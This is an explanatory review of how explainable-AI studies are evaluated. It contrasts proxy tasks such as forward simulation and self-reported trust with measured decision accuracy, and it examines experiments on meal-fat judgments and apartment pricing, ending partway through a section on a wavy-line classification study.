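# Proxy Tasks and Self-Reports as Misleading Stand-Ins in Explainable AI Evaluation

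## What explanation studies measure

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that give people reasons for, or information about, an AI model's outputs. Lenders, employers and hospitals use models that make recommendations to a person, who makes the final decision. The usual argument for adding an explanation is that it helps this person tell good recommendations from bad ones. Some studies of that idea measure how well people decide, while others measure something easier to collect, such as whether people can predict the model's output or say they trust it.

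The experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) are built on a task in which a person looks at a photograph of a meal and decides whether fat makes up 30% or more of its nutrients. A simulated AI, correct for three in every four meals, recommends an answer and explains it. Doctors and loan officers face harder questions, but their decisions have the same parts: a case to judge, a recommendation that may be wrong, an explanation, and a true answer to score the decision against.

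The explanation can take several forms. The AI might show similar examples, here four photographs of other plates with known fat content, and leave the person to draw the conclusion. It might instead give something closer to a rule, which in the nutrition experiments was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. A person could reason from the list that nuts and cream cheese are fatty, so the plate probably is too. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On a photograph, it might highlight a glossy patch of sauce that contributed to the answer "high fat". LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods, get their scores from a simplified approximation of the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) also lists counterfactual examples, which for the meal would be the most similar plate for which the model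 gives the opposite answer.

### Four things to measure

A functional metric needs no participants. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) defines two properties that such metrics often target. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's internal state, and stability is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. To test stability, a programmer could crop the meal photograph slightly, run the model again and check whether the ingredient list stays the same. That check doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the list. Pinto and Paquette treat intelligibility as a separate requirement and point out that an explanation can be very faithful and quite unintelligible, or the reverse.

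In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output. Participants in the nutrition version saw the photograph, the explanation and the true fat content, and then answered "What will the AI decide?" Knowing the true fat content meant that participants didn't need knowledge of food, so their scores reflected how well they understood the AI. If the AI has mistaken beets for bacon, a participant who understands the AI predicts the answer that follows from that mistake. In the related task of counterfactual simulation, a person identifies what would have to change in the input to change the output. Pinto and Paquette set both tasks for a model that detects students gaming a tutoring program. Participants saw a grid of five consecutive student actions and had to pick, for instance, the one change to the grid that would reverse the model's label.

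Self-reports are people's own ratings. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." A widely known questionnaire comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), who define explanation satisfaction in *Metrics for Explainable AI* as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. In their draft items, users rate whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. Users also rate whether it lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to, an ability that a decision task would test. To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners whether the items were relevant and had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control, but neither check involved a decision. Ratings are still the main outcome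 in some new work. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that placing text written by a language model beside XAI charts raised participants' perceived understanding and perceived trust.

Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct. The participant sees the same plate with the AI's recommendation and explanation, but now answers the question about the food and can study the explanation or ignore it.

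### Three levels of evaluation

The standard way of sorting these tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish three levels by who takes part and what they do:

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation has no human participants and uses a formal property of the explanation as a stand-in for its quality.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation has real people doing simplified tasks, and forward simulation is one of their examples.
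- **Application-grounded** evaluation has people doing the real task, ideally the domain experts who would use the system, such as doctors making diagnoses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy tasks" for the level of evaluation that involves no people. Later papers, including the survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), mostly use it for the artificial tasks that people do in human-grounded studies, which is the sense relevant to forward simulation. Self-reports do not belong to any one level, since a researcher can give a questionnaire to a crowd worker or a surgeon. Measuring decision accuracy does not automatically make a study application-grounded. Buçinca and colleagues place their meal task at that level because ordinary people are the intended users. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine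 Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard that would be hard to meet with a simulated AI, because it includes real data from the place where the system will run.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had both practical and scientific reasons for allowing the cheaper levels. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than experts. Any experiment on people takes time and usually needs ethics approval, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage. Some methods are too immature to justify a trial, and some trials would be unethical. A simplified task also lets the researcher hold other factors fixed, for example to find out which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure.

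But they considered functional metrics most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or property in question. They also asked that a paper's claims match its evaluation, so a paper that claims to help a particular application should test its method in that application or on a closely related task. They listed as an open problem which proxies suit which real-world applications, so the links between the levels were not yet established in 2017.

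### The chain from explanation to decision

Anyone who uses a proxy measure as evidence about decisions assumes a chain of causes. A better explanation helps the user understand the model, which helps them judge when to follow the AI, which leads to better decisions. Hoffman and colleagues state a version of this chain "by hypothesis", in which good and satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model (the user's internal picture of how the system works), which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. A functional metric tests only the start of the chain, the explanation itself. Forward simulation tests the user's understanding but not the later steps, and a satisfaction rating measures only the user's feeling of understanding.

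An explanation can fail to produce understanding because it is too dense to follow, or because it is easy to follow but wrong about the model. People can also overestimate what they have learned. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped after they took a test of their mental model.

A person who understands the model may still not know when to follow it. In one of the nutrition items, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone could know that the AI compares plates by appearance and still not look closely enough to catch this. The skill of judging when to follow an AI is usually called appropriate reliance, commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. According to the review *In Search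 of Verifiability* (2023), explanations have often failed to produce appropriate reliance, and in many studies they made it worse. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring reliance, because a person short of time may follow an AI they distrust. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates trust, an attitude towards the whole system, from reliance, the behaviour of following or overriding particular recommendations.

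People who correctly judge whether an AI's answer is right can still make a bad decision. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but a doctor who correctly rejects a suggested diagnosis still has to find the true one.

An explanation can also improve people's decisions without teaching them when the AI errs. If the AI is usually right, persuading people to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. Detecting this requires measuring their accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

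### Splitting decision accuracy

Let *q* be the model's accuracy, *c* the user's accuracy on cases where the model is right, and *w* the user's accuracy on cases where it is wrong. Then:

**decision accuracy = *q*·*c* + (1 − *q*)·*w***

In the framework of Schoeffer and colleagues, people decide correctly either by following a correct recommendation or by overriding a wrong one. The two terms match these two cases. In a yes-or-no task, 1 − *w* is the rate of overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong), and 1 − *c* is the rate of underreliance (rejecting the AI when it is right).

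Suppose the model is right in 7 cases out of 10. A person who always follows it scores 70%, and one who always does the opposite scores 30%. A person who follows 7 of the 10 recommendations could score anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7. How often people follow the AI therefore says little about how well they decide, and the overall score says little about how they got there. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the second point with two hypothetical explanations, restated here in terms of *c* and *w* for a model with *q* = 0.70:

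| Condition | Recommendations followed | *c* | *w* | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Explanation that encourages doubt | 30% | 0.43 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Explanation that encourages agreement | 90% | 0.86 | 0.00 | 60% |

Both explanations add ten points. With the one that encourages doubt, people catch every error but reject more than half of the good advice. With the one that encourages agreement, they catch no errors. This difference would matter a great deal to a hospital that wants a human check on its AI. Both groups would have done better by following the model every time.

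The formula also shows why persuading people to follow a model can raise their accuracy. Each point of *c* adds *q* points to the total and each point of *w* adds only 1 − *q*, so with a model that is right 75% of the time, a point of *c* adds three times as much as a point of *w*. If someone cannot tell good advice from bad and follows a share *a* of all recommendations, then *c* = *a* and *w* = 1 − *a*, and expected accuracy is (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)·*a*. For any model better than a coin flip, this rises steadily with *a* and reaches its maximum, *q*, when the person follows every recommendation. To do better than the model alone, people must correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting its right answers, so (1 − *q*)·*w* must exceed *q*·(1 − *c*).

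Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved decision accuracy by making participants follow the AI more, whether or not its advice was correct. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that participants became better at catching the AI's errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise criticize accuracy as a measure of reliance because it shows whether the final decision was correct, but not whether the person could tell good advice from bad.

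*c* and *w* can change with the model's accuracy, even for the same user and explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on less accurate ones. Values measured with a 75% accurate model may not hold for a 95% accurate one, so it would be risky to change only *q* in the formula.

### Two baselines

To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see the same AI recommendations without it. They also need a group with no AI. In the nutrition experiment, participants were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% when explanations were added. Without the recommendation-only group, explanations would have appeared to raise accuracy by 28 points, although it was already 22 points higher with recommendations alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence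 Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes the same problem in its own data, where leaving out the group with unexplained predictions would have led to the "reasonable but flawed inference" that explainable AI enhances decisions.

Even studies with real experts can fail to isolate the effect of explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anesthesiologists used historical surgery data to judge the risk of hypoxemia (low blood oxygen). The doctors did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. No condition gave them the model's score without the explanations, so the result is good evidence for the system as a whole but can't be attributed to the explanations.

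The group without AI shows whether the AI helps at all. People can do better with an explained AI than with an unexplained one, yet do worse with either than they would alone. This group also provides a baseline for *w*. If, on cases the model gets wrong, unaided people are right 60% of the time and assisted people 40%, the advice is causing errors that people would otherwise have avoided. The two comparisons can give different results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone.

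## The experiment that compared prediction, ratings and decisions

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether proxy measures would lead a design team to choose the same explanation as a test of people's decisions would. Using the meal photographs described above, they compared two kinds of explanation in a forward simulation task, where people predicted what the AI would do, and in a decision task. They collected ratings in both. They hypothesized that results on a proxy task may not predict results on the actual task, and that trust and preference may not predict how well people decide. One clear mismatch is enough to support hypotheses worded this way, but it doesn't show how often a design team should expect one.

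### The same plates in two tasks

Both experiments used 24 photographs. Each participant who saw explanations answered 12 questions with example-based explanations and 12 with ingredient lists, and the researchers varied which type came first. Buçinca and colleagues call the example-based explanations inductive and the ingredient lists deductive, after the kind of reasoning each requires.

The researchers scripted the AI's mistakes. It got 6 of the 24 plates wrong, always at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, but the food in each mistake varied between participants. Each participant therefore saw three mistakes with examples and three with ingredient lists.

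In the simulation experiment, participants predicted what the AI would answer. The researchers recruited 200 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept 183 after excluding people who failed common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?" For the decision experiment, they recruited 113 people in the same way and kept 102, who judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. The explanations differed slightly from those in the simulation experiment because they included the AI's answer, for instance that the listed ingredients did make up 30% or more fat.

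The results for the two explanation types were as follows. Values with an asterisk follow by arithmetic from the other reported figures.

| Measure | Simulation, examples | Simulation, ingredient list | Decision, examples | Decision, ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 0.72* | 0.72* | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
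| Overall accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.74* | 0.73* |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38%* | 37%* | 63% |

### The reversal in preferences

The bottom row shows the clearest mismatch. Of the participants who predicted the AI's answers, 62% said they would rather use the example-based AI to evaluate food. Of those who made decisions, 63% preferred the AI with ingredient lists. Most of the decision-makers also said they trusted this AI more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%).

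With only 65 people, the 63% is just distinguishable from an even split (p = 0.05). The evidence for a difference between the tasks is stronger. Support for examples fell from 62% to 37%, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if both groups had the same preferences. The trust ratings moved the same way, but by small amounts on a five-point scale.

The swing shows that ratings from a simulation task can differ from the ratings people give when they make decisions. It is less clear that the simulation ratings would have misled the design team. The simulation participants preferred examples, and people also caught more of the AI's mistakes with examples, although a random choice between the two explanation types would have picked the better one half the time. The 65 people in the decision task, whose decisions the researchers scored, gave the other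 type higher ratings. The experiment therefore gives stronger grounds for distrusting preferences as a guide to performance than for distrusting the particular preferences that the simulation task produced.

### The gap on the AI's mistakes

In the decision task, the two explanations look almost the same on overall accuracy. The formula from the previous section gives:

- **Examples:** 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74
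- **Ingredient lists:** 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

People with examples were right on 63% of the plates that the AI got wrong, compared with 48% for people with ingredient lists. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so this 15-point gap adds less than four points to the difference in overall accuracy. People with examples did three points worse on the other questions, which may well be chance, and this offsets more than two of those points.

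Whether people score higher overall with examples or with ingredient lists therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If the same accuracies held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would score 76.5% with examples and 77.7% with ingredient lists, but those accuracies might not hold for a better system.

The 15-point gap is based on few observations. With three mistakes per explanation type, the 65 participants gave 195 relevant answers per type. On average, they corrected 1.9 of the three mistakes with examples and 1.4 with ingredient lists. The statistical test appropriately compared each person with themselves and gave p = 0.01. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26 points, so examples probably helped more with these mistakes, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

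That interval also accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling 65 people, not for the uncertainty from writing only a handful of mistakes. When the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, the four example photographs showed fries, so people who compared them with the plate had a chance of spotting the mistake. If the AI confused two foods that look alike, the mistake would be harder to spot from photographs and might be easier to spot from a list of ingredients. A different set of mistakes could therefore widen, close or reverse the gap.

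It's also unclear whether examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes or ingredient lists made it harder. Answering this requires comparing both with the 19 people who saw only recommendations, but Buçinca and colleagues report only that group's overall accuracy, 0.68. The group could have had an accuracy of 0.70 when the AI was right and 0.62 when it was wrong, which would mean that examples made no difference to catching mistakes and ingredient lists made people worse at it. Accuracies of 0.75 and 0.47 would give the same overall figure, but would mean that examples helped and ingredient lists had no effect.

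### Did explanations help at all?

The most important result for explainable AI is the rise from 0.68 to 0.74 when people saw explanations as well as recommendations, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

The test behind this result treats every answer as if it came from a different person. The analysis uses all 2,016 answers, but these came from only 84 people across the two groups. Someone who knows a lot about food will tend to do well on all 24 plates, so their answers carry less information than answers from 24 different people. The reported p-value is 0.02. Under the usual correction for repeated answers, a correlation of little more than 0.01 between answers from the same person would raise it above 0.05. The analysis used the same kind of test for the small rise in self-rated understanding, from 3.67 to 3.84, when explanations were present.

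The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much individuals differ and allows for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used one for this reason in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments on apartment prices. But no correction of this kind would remove the benefit of having the AI, because people with AI recommendations of either kind beat people without them by 26 points.

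Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. This may be partly because they had little to add, since the unaided group scored 46%, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. A nutritionist who could recognise a fatty meal without help might use the same explanations differently.

### Prediction scores that did not differ

Simulation accuracy was 0.64 for both explanations, and 0.40 and 0.41 on the AI's mistakes. Forward simulation probably missed a difference that showed up in the decision task, but this is weaker evidence against forward simulation than it seems.

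Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would therefore have scored 75%. Participants did worse. They predicted a correct answer for about 72% of the plates the AI got right and about 60% of the plates it got wrong, so they could hardly tell when it would make a mistake, with either explanation. When everyone does this badly, a test is unlikely to show that one explanation is better than the other.

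The lack of a significant difference also doesn't establish that the explanations were equally good for prediction. To show that, the researchers would have had to name in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then rule out anything bigger. With three mistakes per person for each type, they could easily have missed a difference of several points. They also didn't test directly whether the gap between explanations differed between the two tasks. Finding a significant gap in one experiment but not the other suggests that it did, but doesn't establish it. Buçinca and colleagues themselves describe the contrast in performance as "less pronounced" than the contrast in ratings.

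Later work has mostly taken the result as a reason for caution about proxy tasks. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites it in calling for proxy tasks with "a verified connection to actual tasks." *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which uses forward simulation as its main outcome, accepts that the scores may not carry over to decisions. It defends the task as a minimal requirement, arguing that an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a simple setting is unlikely to help them decide in practice. The nutrition experiments count slightly against this defence, because people corrected 63% of the AI's mistakes with explanations that had barely helped others predict those mistakes. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the people making decisions could see the AI's answer.

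### Attention as an explanation

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because they make different demands on attention. In the simulation task, participants have to study the explanation because the question is about the AI. In the decision task, the question is about the food, so they can accept or reject the recommendation without studying the explanation. The researchers cite evidence that people avoid mental effort unless something forces them to make it, even in medical diagnosis.

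This could explain the reversal in preferences. Simulation participants rated ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and 61% said the lists took more thinking. They had to think about the explanations, and they preferred the easier kind. The researchers suspect that decision-makers also found the lists too demanding but avoided the work by going along with the AI, which would explain why they accepted more of its mistakes. Decision-makers might also have assumed that an AI was more competent if its explanations took more thought.

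The experiments don't test this account directly. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the simulation task, and they report no measure of how closely anyone looked at the explanations, such as time spent on each question. Attention alone also wasn't enough for people to catch the AI's errors reliably. When the AI's examples or ingredients were wrong, simulation participants still accepted them as appropriate about half the time, even though they could see the true fat content.

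The reversal may have little to do with attention. Simulation participants could check the AI against the true fat content, while decision-makers had only their own unreliable knowledge of food. Perhaps a confident list of ingredients impresses people only when they can't tell that it's wrong.

### The effect of thinking aloud

The best evidence that attention, rather than access to the facts, explains the difference in preferences between the tasks comes from a small third study. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision experiment. Instead, 8 of the 11 preferred examples, 9 said they trusted them more and 10 found them easier to understand, much as in the simulation task. These participants didn't know the true fat content, so access to the facts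 can't explain their preferences. The researchers concluded that talking about the explanations had made people think harder about them.

If thinking aloud changes how people behave, this matters well beyond food photographs, because designers routinely ask people to think aloud when testing an interface. But only 11 people took part in the think-aloud study. If the underlying preference were evenly split, a result at least as lopsided as 8 to 3 would occur more than a fifth of the time. The participants also differed from the online workers in education and setting, and no comparable group did the task silently in the laboratory.

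Participants' responses to the AI's mistakes are harder to reconcile with the other results. Many said that examples made mistakes easier to identify, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when it showed examples. Some didn't notice that the plate differed from the four photographs, and others thought it was similar enough. In the online experiment, by contrast, people had accepted fewer mistakes with examples.

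*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which concerns conversations with AI assistants, raises the possibility that thinking aloud is a sign that users are already engaged and does not make them more engaged. Everyone in the nutrition study was told to think aloud, so the group was not limited to people who chose to talk. But people who volunteer for a laboratory study may still be more engaged than people doing ten minutes of paid work online.

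A larger think-aloud study only partially supports the attention account. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 26 people talked through their reasoning as they made decisions with two kinds of explanation. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. One explanation was a LIME feature attribution, and the other showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data.

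Thinking aloud didn't lead people in this study to prefer examples overall. Eleven people preferred feature attributions, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Thinking aloud also didn't protect people from overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with feature attributions than they had done alone, but they didn't do worse with examples. Overall accuracy with examples was 71% on both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% with feature attributions. Seven of the eleven people who preferred feature attributions had made better decisions with examples.

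The researchers conclude that lack of engagement can't fully explain overreliance, since their participants were fairly engaged and feature attributions still misled them. They warn that the sample is small and that quieter participants might behave differently. For the nutrition experiments, the study independently supports the claim that people don't always prefer what helps them decide, but it gives less support to the idea that attention explains the difference.

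### Replications and similar experiments

Buçinca and colleagues write that they repeated both online experiments with an "almost identical setup" and got the same main results in terms of significance. They report this in one sentence, without numbers. A successful repeat makes it less likely that the results were a fluke of one group of participants. But a near-identical study could use the same foods, hand-written mistakes and method of analysis, so it can't show whether the results depend on them.

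No other team seems to have repeated the pair of experiments. The closest parallel is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which was submitted a few weeks before the nutrition study appeared. It also compared rules with examples, but for a fictitious system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose. After a learning phase, 45 people without diabetes predicted the system's advice in new situations. Another 45 made the dosing decisions themselves, with help from a version that was right two-thirds of the time. In each experiment, a third of the participants saw "if... then" rules, a third saw examples and a third saw no explanation.

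Neither explanation significantly improved people's predictions or decisions, so the proxy task and the decision task agreed, though with about 15 people per group both could have missed a sizeable effect. On a different test of understanding, people who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor that had determined the system's advice. A team that relied on that test would have chosen rules, but there was no evidence that rules improved decisions. Both explanations made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong.

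Other studies conflict with the finding that examples help people catch mistakes. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, tested explanations with 659 people who identified handwritten digits and 665 who judged whether reviews were positive. Example-based explanations were the most persuasive and led to overreliance. They raised agreement with the AI on digits in general, and on reviews when the AI was uncertain. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples also relied more on wrong recommendations, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

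Some of this disagreement may come from which examples people saw. Cau and colleagues showed cases from the class that the AI had predicted, so when the AI mistook a 4 for a 9, participants saw a row of 9s. Cau and colleagues think this is why the examples were so convincing. In the income and biography study, participants saw the nearest cases whatever their class, along with the true answer and the AI's prediction for each. When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, they took this as a strong hint not to trust it. The nutrition examples were closer to the row of 9s, since all four plates supported the AI's recommendation. Participants could catch a mistake only by noticing that the food in the photographs was different.

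## Why predicting the model differs from deciding well

Participants in the nutrition study predicted the AI too poorly for the study to be a fair test of forward simulation. A better-designed simulation test might better distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But a team that wants better decisions also needs to know whether people who can predict a model decide well with its help.

### How a simulation test works

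Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a careful version of the test:

1. Participants study some examples, each with the true answer and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predict the model's output for new inputs.
3. They study the same examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. If someone correctly predicts 60% of the outputs in step 2 and 70% in step 4, the score is 10 percentage points. The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model without help by guessing that it will give the right answer. To make that strategy useless, Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was right on only half of them.

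When a study compares people with themselves, some of the improvement may come from practice, because by step 4 participants have had a second look at both the examples and the test inputs. A researcher can avoid this by giving explanations to one randomly chosen group and not to another, but this usually takes more participants, because some people are better at the task to begin with.

Studies also differ in what the explanation covers. In the procedure above, it covers only the examples participants study, so they have to learn something general about the model and apply it to new cases. In the nutrition study, participants saw an explanation of the plate they were judging, with the AI's answer hidden.

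The counterfactual version changes an input whose output the participant already knows. Suppose the AI has classified a plate whose ingredients include nuts and cream cheese as high in fat. The participant predicts whether the AI would give the same answer without the cream cheese. The explanation covers only the original plate, and the score is again accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. The researcher chooses the change here, whereas Pinto and Paquette's participants and the users in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) have to find it themselves.

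### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can reveal the model's output, which lets participants predict the output without learning anything about the model. Researchers call this label leakage. For example, LIME explanations often come with the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees "92% high fat" can answer "high fat".

Ordinary wording can also leak the model's answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the model's explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." They estimate that even explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one standard set of language questions and 97% in another.

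Their remedy is to check whether a predictor can work out the output from the explanation alone. They then calculate the gain from explanations separately for those that leak and those that don't, and average the two:

**leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)**

Giving the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight stops leaking explanations from dominating the score just because there are more of them. But if 97% of explanations leak, the 30 in every 1,000 that don't carry half the weight, and the score becomes very noisy. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) similarly warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the adjustment. Leakage also affects tests in which software predicts in place of people. In one such test, reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan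 and colleagues, 2026), a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class beat all the real methods.

Hase and colleagues don't think leakage makes an explanation bad, and they are probably right, since a good reason for an answer tends to make the answer obvious. Leakage is a problem for tests that ask participants to predict the model's output. In a decision task, the AI's recommendation is already on the screen, so the explanation can't give it away. When researchers hide the output to prevent leakage, they ask participants to work out what a decision-maker would be told.

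### Predicting the output and judging the truth

A decision-maker who can see the model's recommendation still has to judge whether it is right. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) separates three things a person might understand: the correct answers, the model's answers, and the cases where the model is wrong. Simulation tests knowledge of the model's answers. To find the model's errors, a person also needs to know something about the correct answers.

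Chen argues that unless people bring some intuitions about the task, an explanation may teach them how the model answers but can't show them where it errs. For example, someone may correctly predict that the AI will answer "high fat" because it has listed bacon, but they still have to recognise the beets on the plate to see that the answer is wrong.

The formula for decision accuracy shows how far the two skills can come apart. Take a model that is right 75% of the time (*q* = 0.75) and three imaginary kinds of user:

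| User | Outputs predicted correctly | *c* | *w* | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers, who know the model well and always accept its advice | 95% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| Checkers, who know it less well but judge each recommendation | 80% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Experts, who know every true answer and nothing about the model | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The checkers' score is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.84. If one explanation produced followers and another produced checkers, a team that chose by simulation accuracy would pick the one that led to decisions that were nine points worse. The experts have the lowest simulation accuracy because they can do no better than guess that the model will be right.

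These numbers are invented, so they show that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens. The ranking also depends on the model's accuracy. With the same *c* and *w*, followers would outperform checkers if the model were right more than about 88% of the time. Even then, the followers' advantage would come from accepting good advice, which they could do without being able to predict it.

Predicting a model could plausibly help people decide well, because someone who knows the model's rule may notice when it doesn't fit a case. For example, if a model adds the same amount to an apartment's price for every bathroom, a person who knows this should be suspicious of its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

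### Transparent models and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some saw a clear model that displayed these amounts, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw a black box that gave only the price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers built both versions to give the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from how the model was presented.

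The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, they estimated the prices of twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model didn't account for this, so its predictions for them were too high.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting the prices it would give. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's on average, so following it would have helped.

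On the unusual apartments, transparency made people's estimates worse. For the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people with a transparent model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did. The researchers made up this apartment, so it had no sale price, and calling the model's price a mistake assumes, reasonably, that a third bathroom adds much less than $350,000 to a one-bedroom home. For the apartment with two bathrooms, people with the transparent model gave estimates further from the actual sale price than people with the black box did, and people with no model did better than both groups. A second experiment with 750 people, which lowered the prices to match typical American ones, gave much the same results.

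The results don't establish that being good at predicting the model made people bad at catching its mistakes, because the clear eight-feature model was the hardest to predict. The main comparisons on the unusual apartments combined that model with the clear two-feature one. The fourth experiment gives a cleaner comparison because all 800 participants had a two-feature model. In the earlier experiments, people predicted this model better when they could see its internals. In the fourth, as before, participants who saw the internals stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than those who didn't, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

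The researchers' main explanation is information overload. People busy with coefficients may not have noticed the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since the warning improved people's estimates and left no significant difference between the clear model and the black box. The third experiment also supports it. In that experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before seeing any model, and those who then saw a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

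A pilot study for the third experiment suggests another possible cause. People who had been using the clear two-feature model gave estimates for a new apartment that were closer to the model's prediction, before they had seen that prediction. They had apparently learned to use the model's rule themselves. The researchers see this as a potential benefit of simple models, and for ordinary apartments it probably is. But a person who prices apartments by the model's rule will also tend to make the model's mistakes, and so will be less useful as a check on it.

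In the first two experiments, the guessing task may have made participants' own estimates worse. Their guesses about the model's price stayed on the screen while they gave those estimates, so people who had correctly predicted an inflated price were looking at a high number. The guessing task can't be the only cause, because the fourth experiment didn't include it and the clear model still made estimates worse. Even so, researchers who want to measure both skills should probably be careful about asking for both at once.

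All four experiments used laypeople, linear models and apartments from one neighbourhood, with only a few unusual cases. A professional valuer might have spotted the third bathroom at once and used the coefficients to work out how much to subtract.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

A simulation score can also overstate how well people understand a model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line was random except for one short stretch, which contained a peak in class A and a valley in class B. A heatmap was supposed to highlight that stretch. It didn't show which shape went with which class, so participants had to work this out over 20 practice rounds with feedback before making 20 predictions without it.

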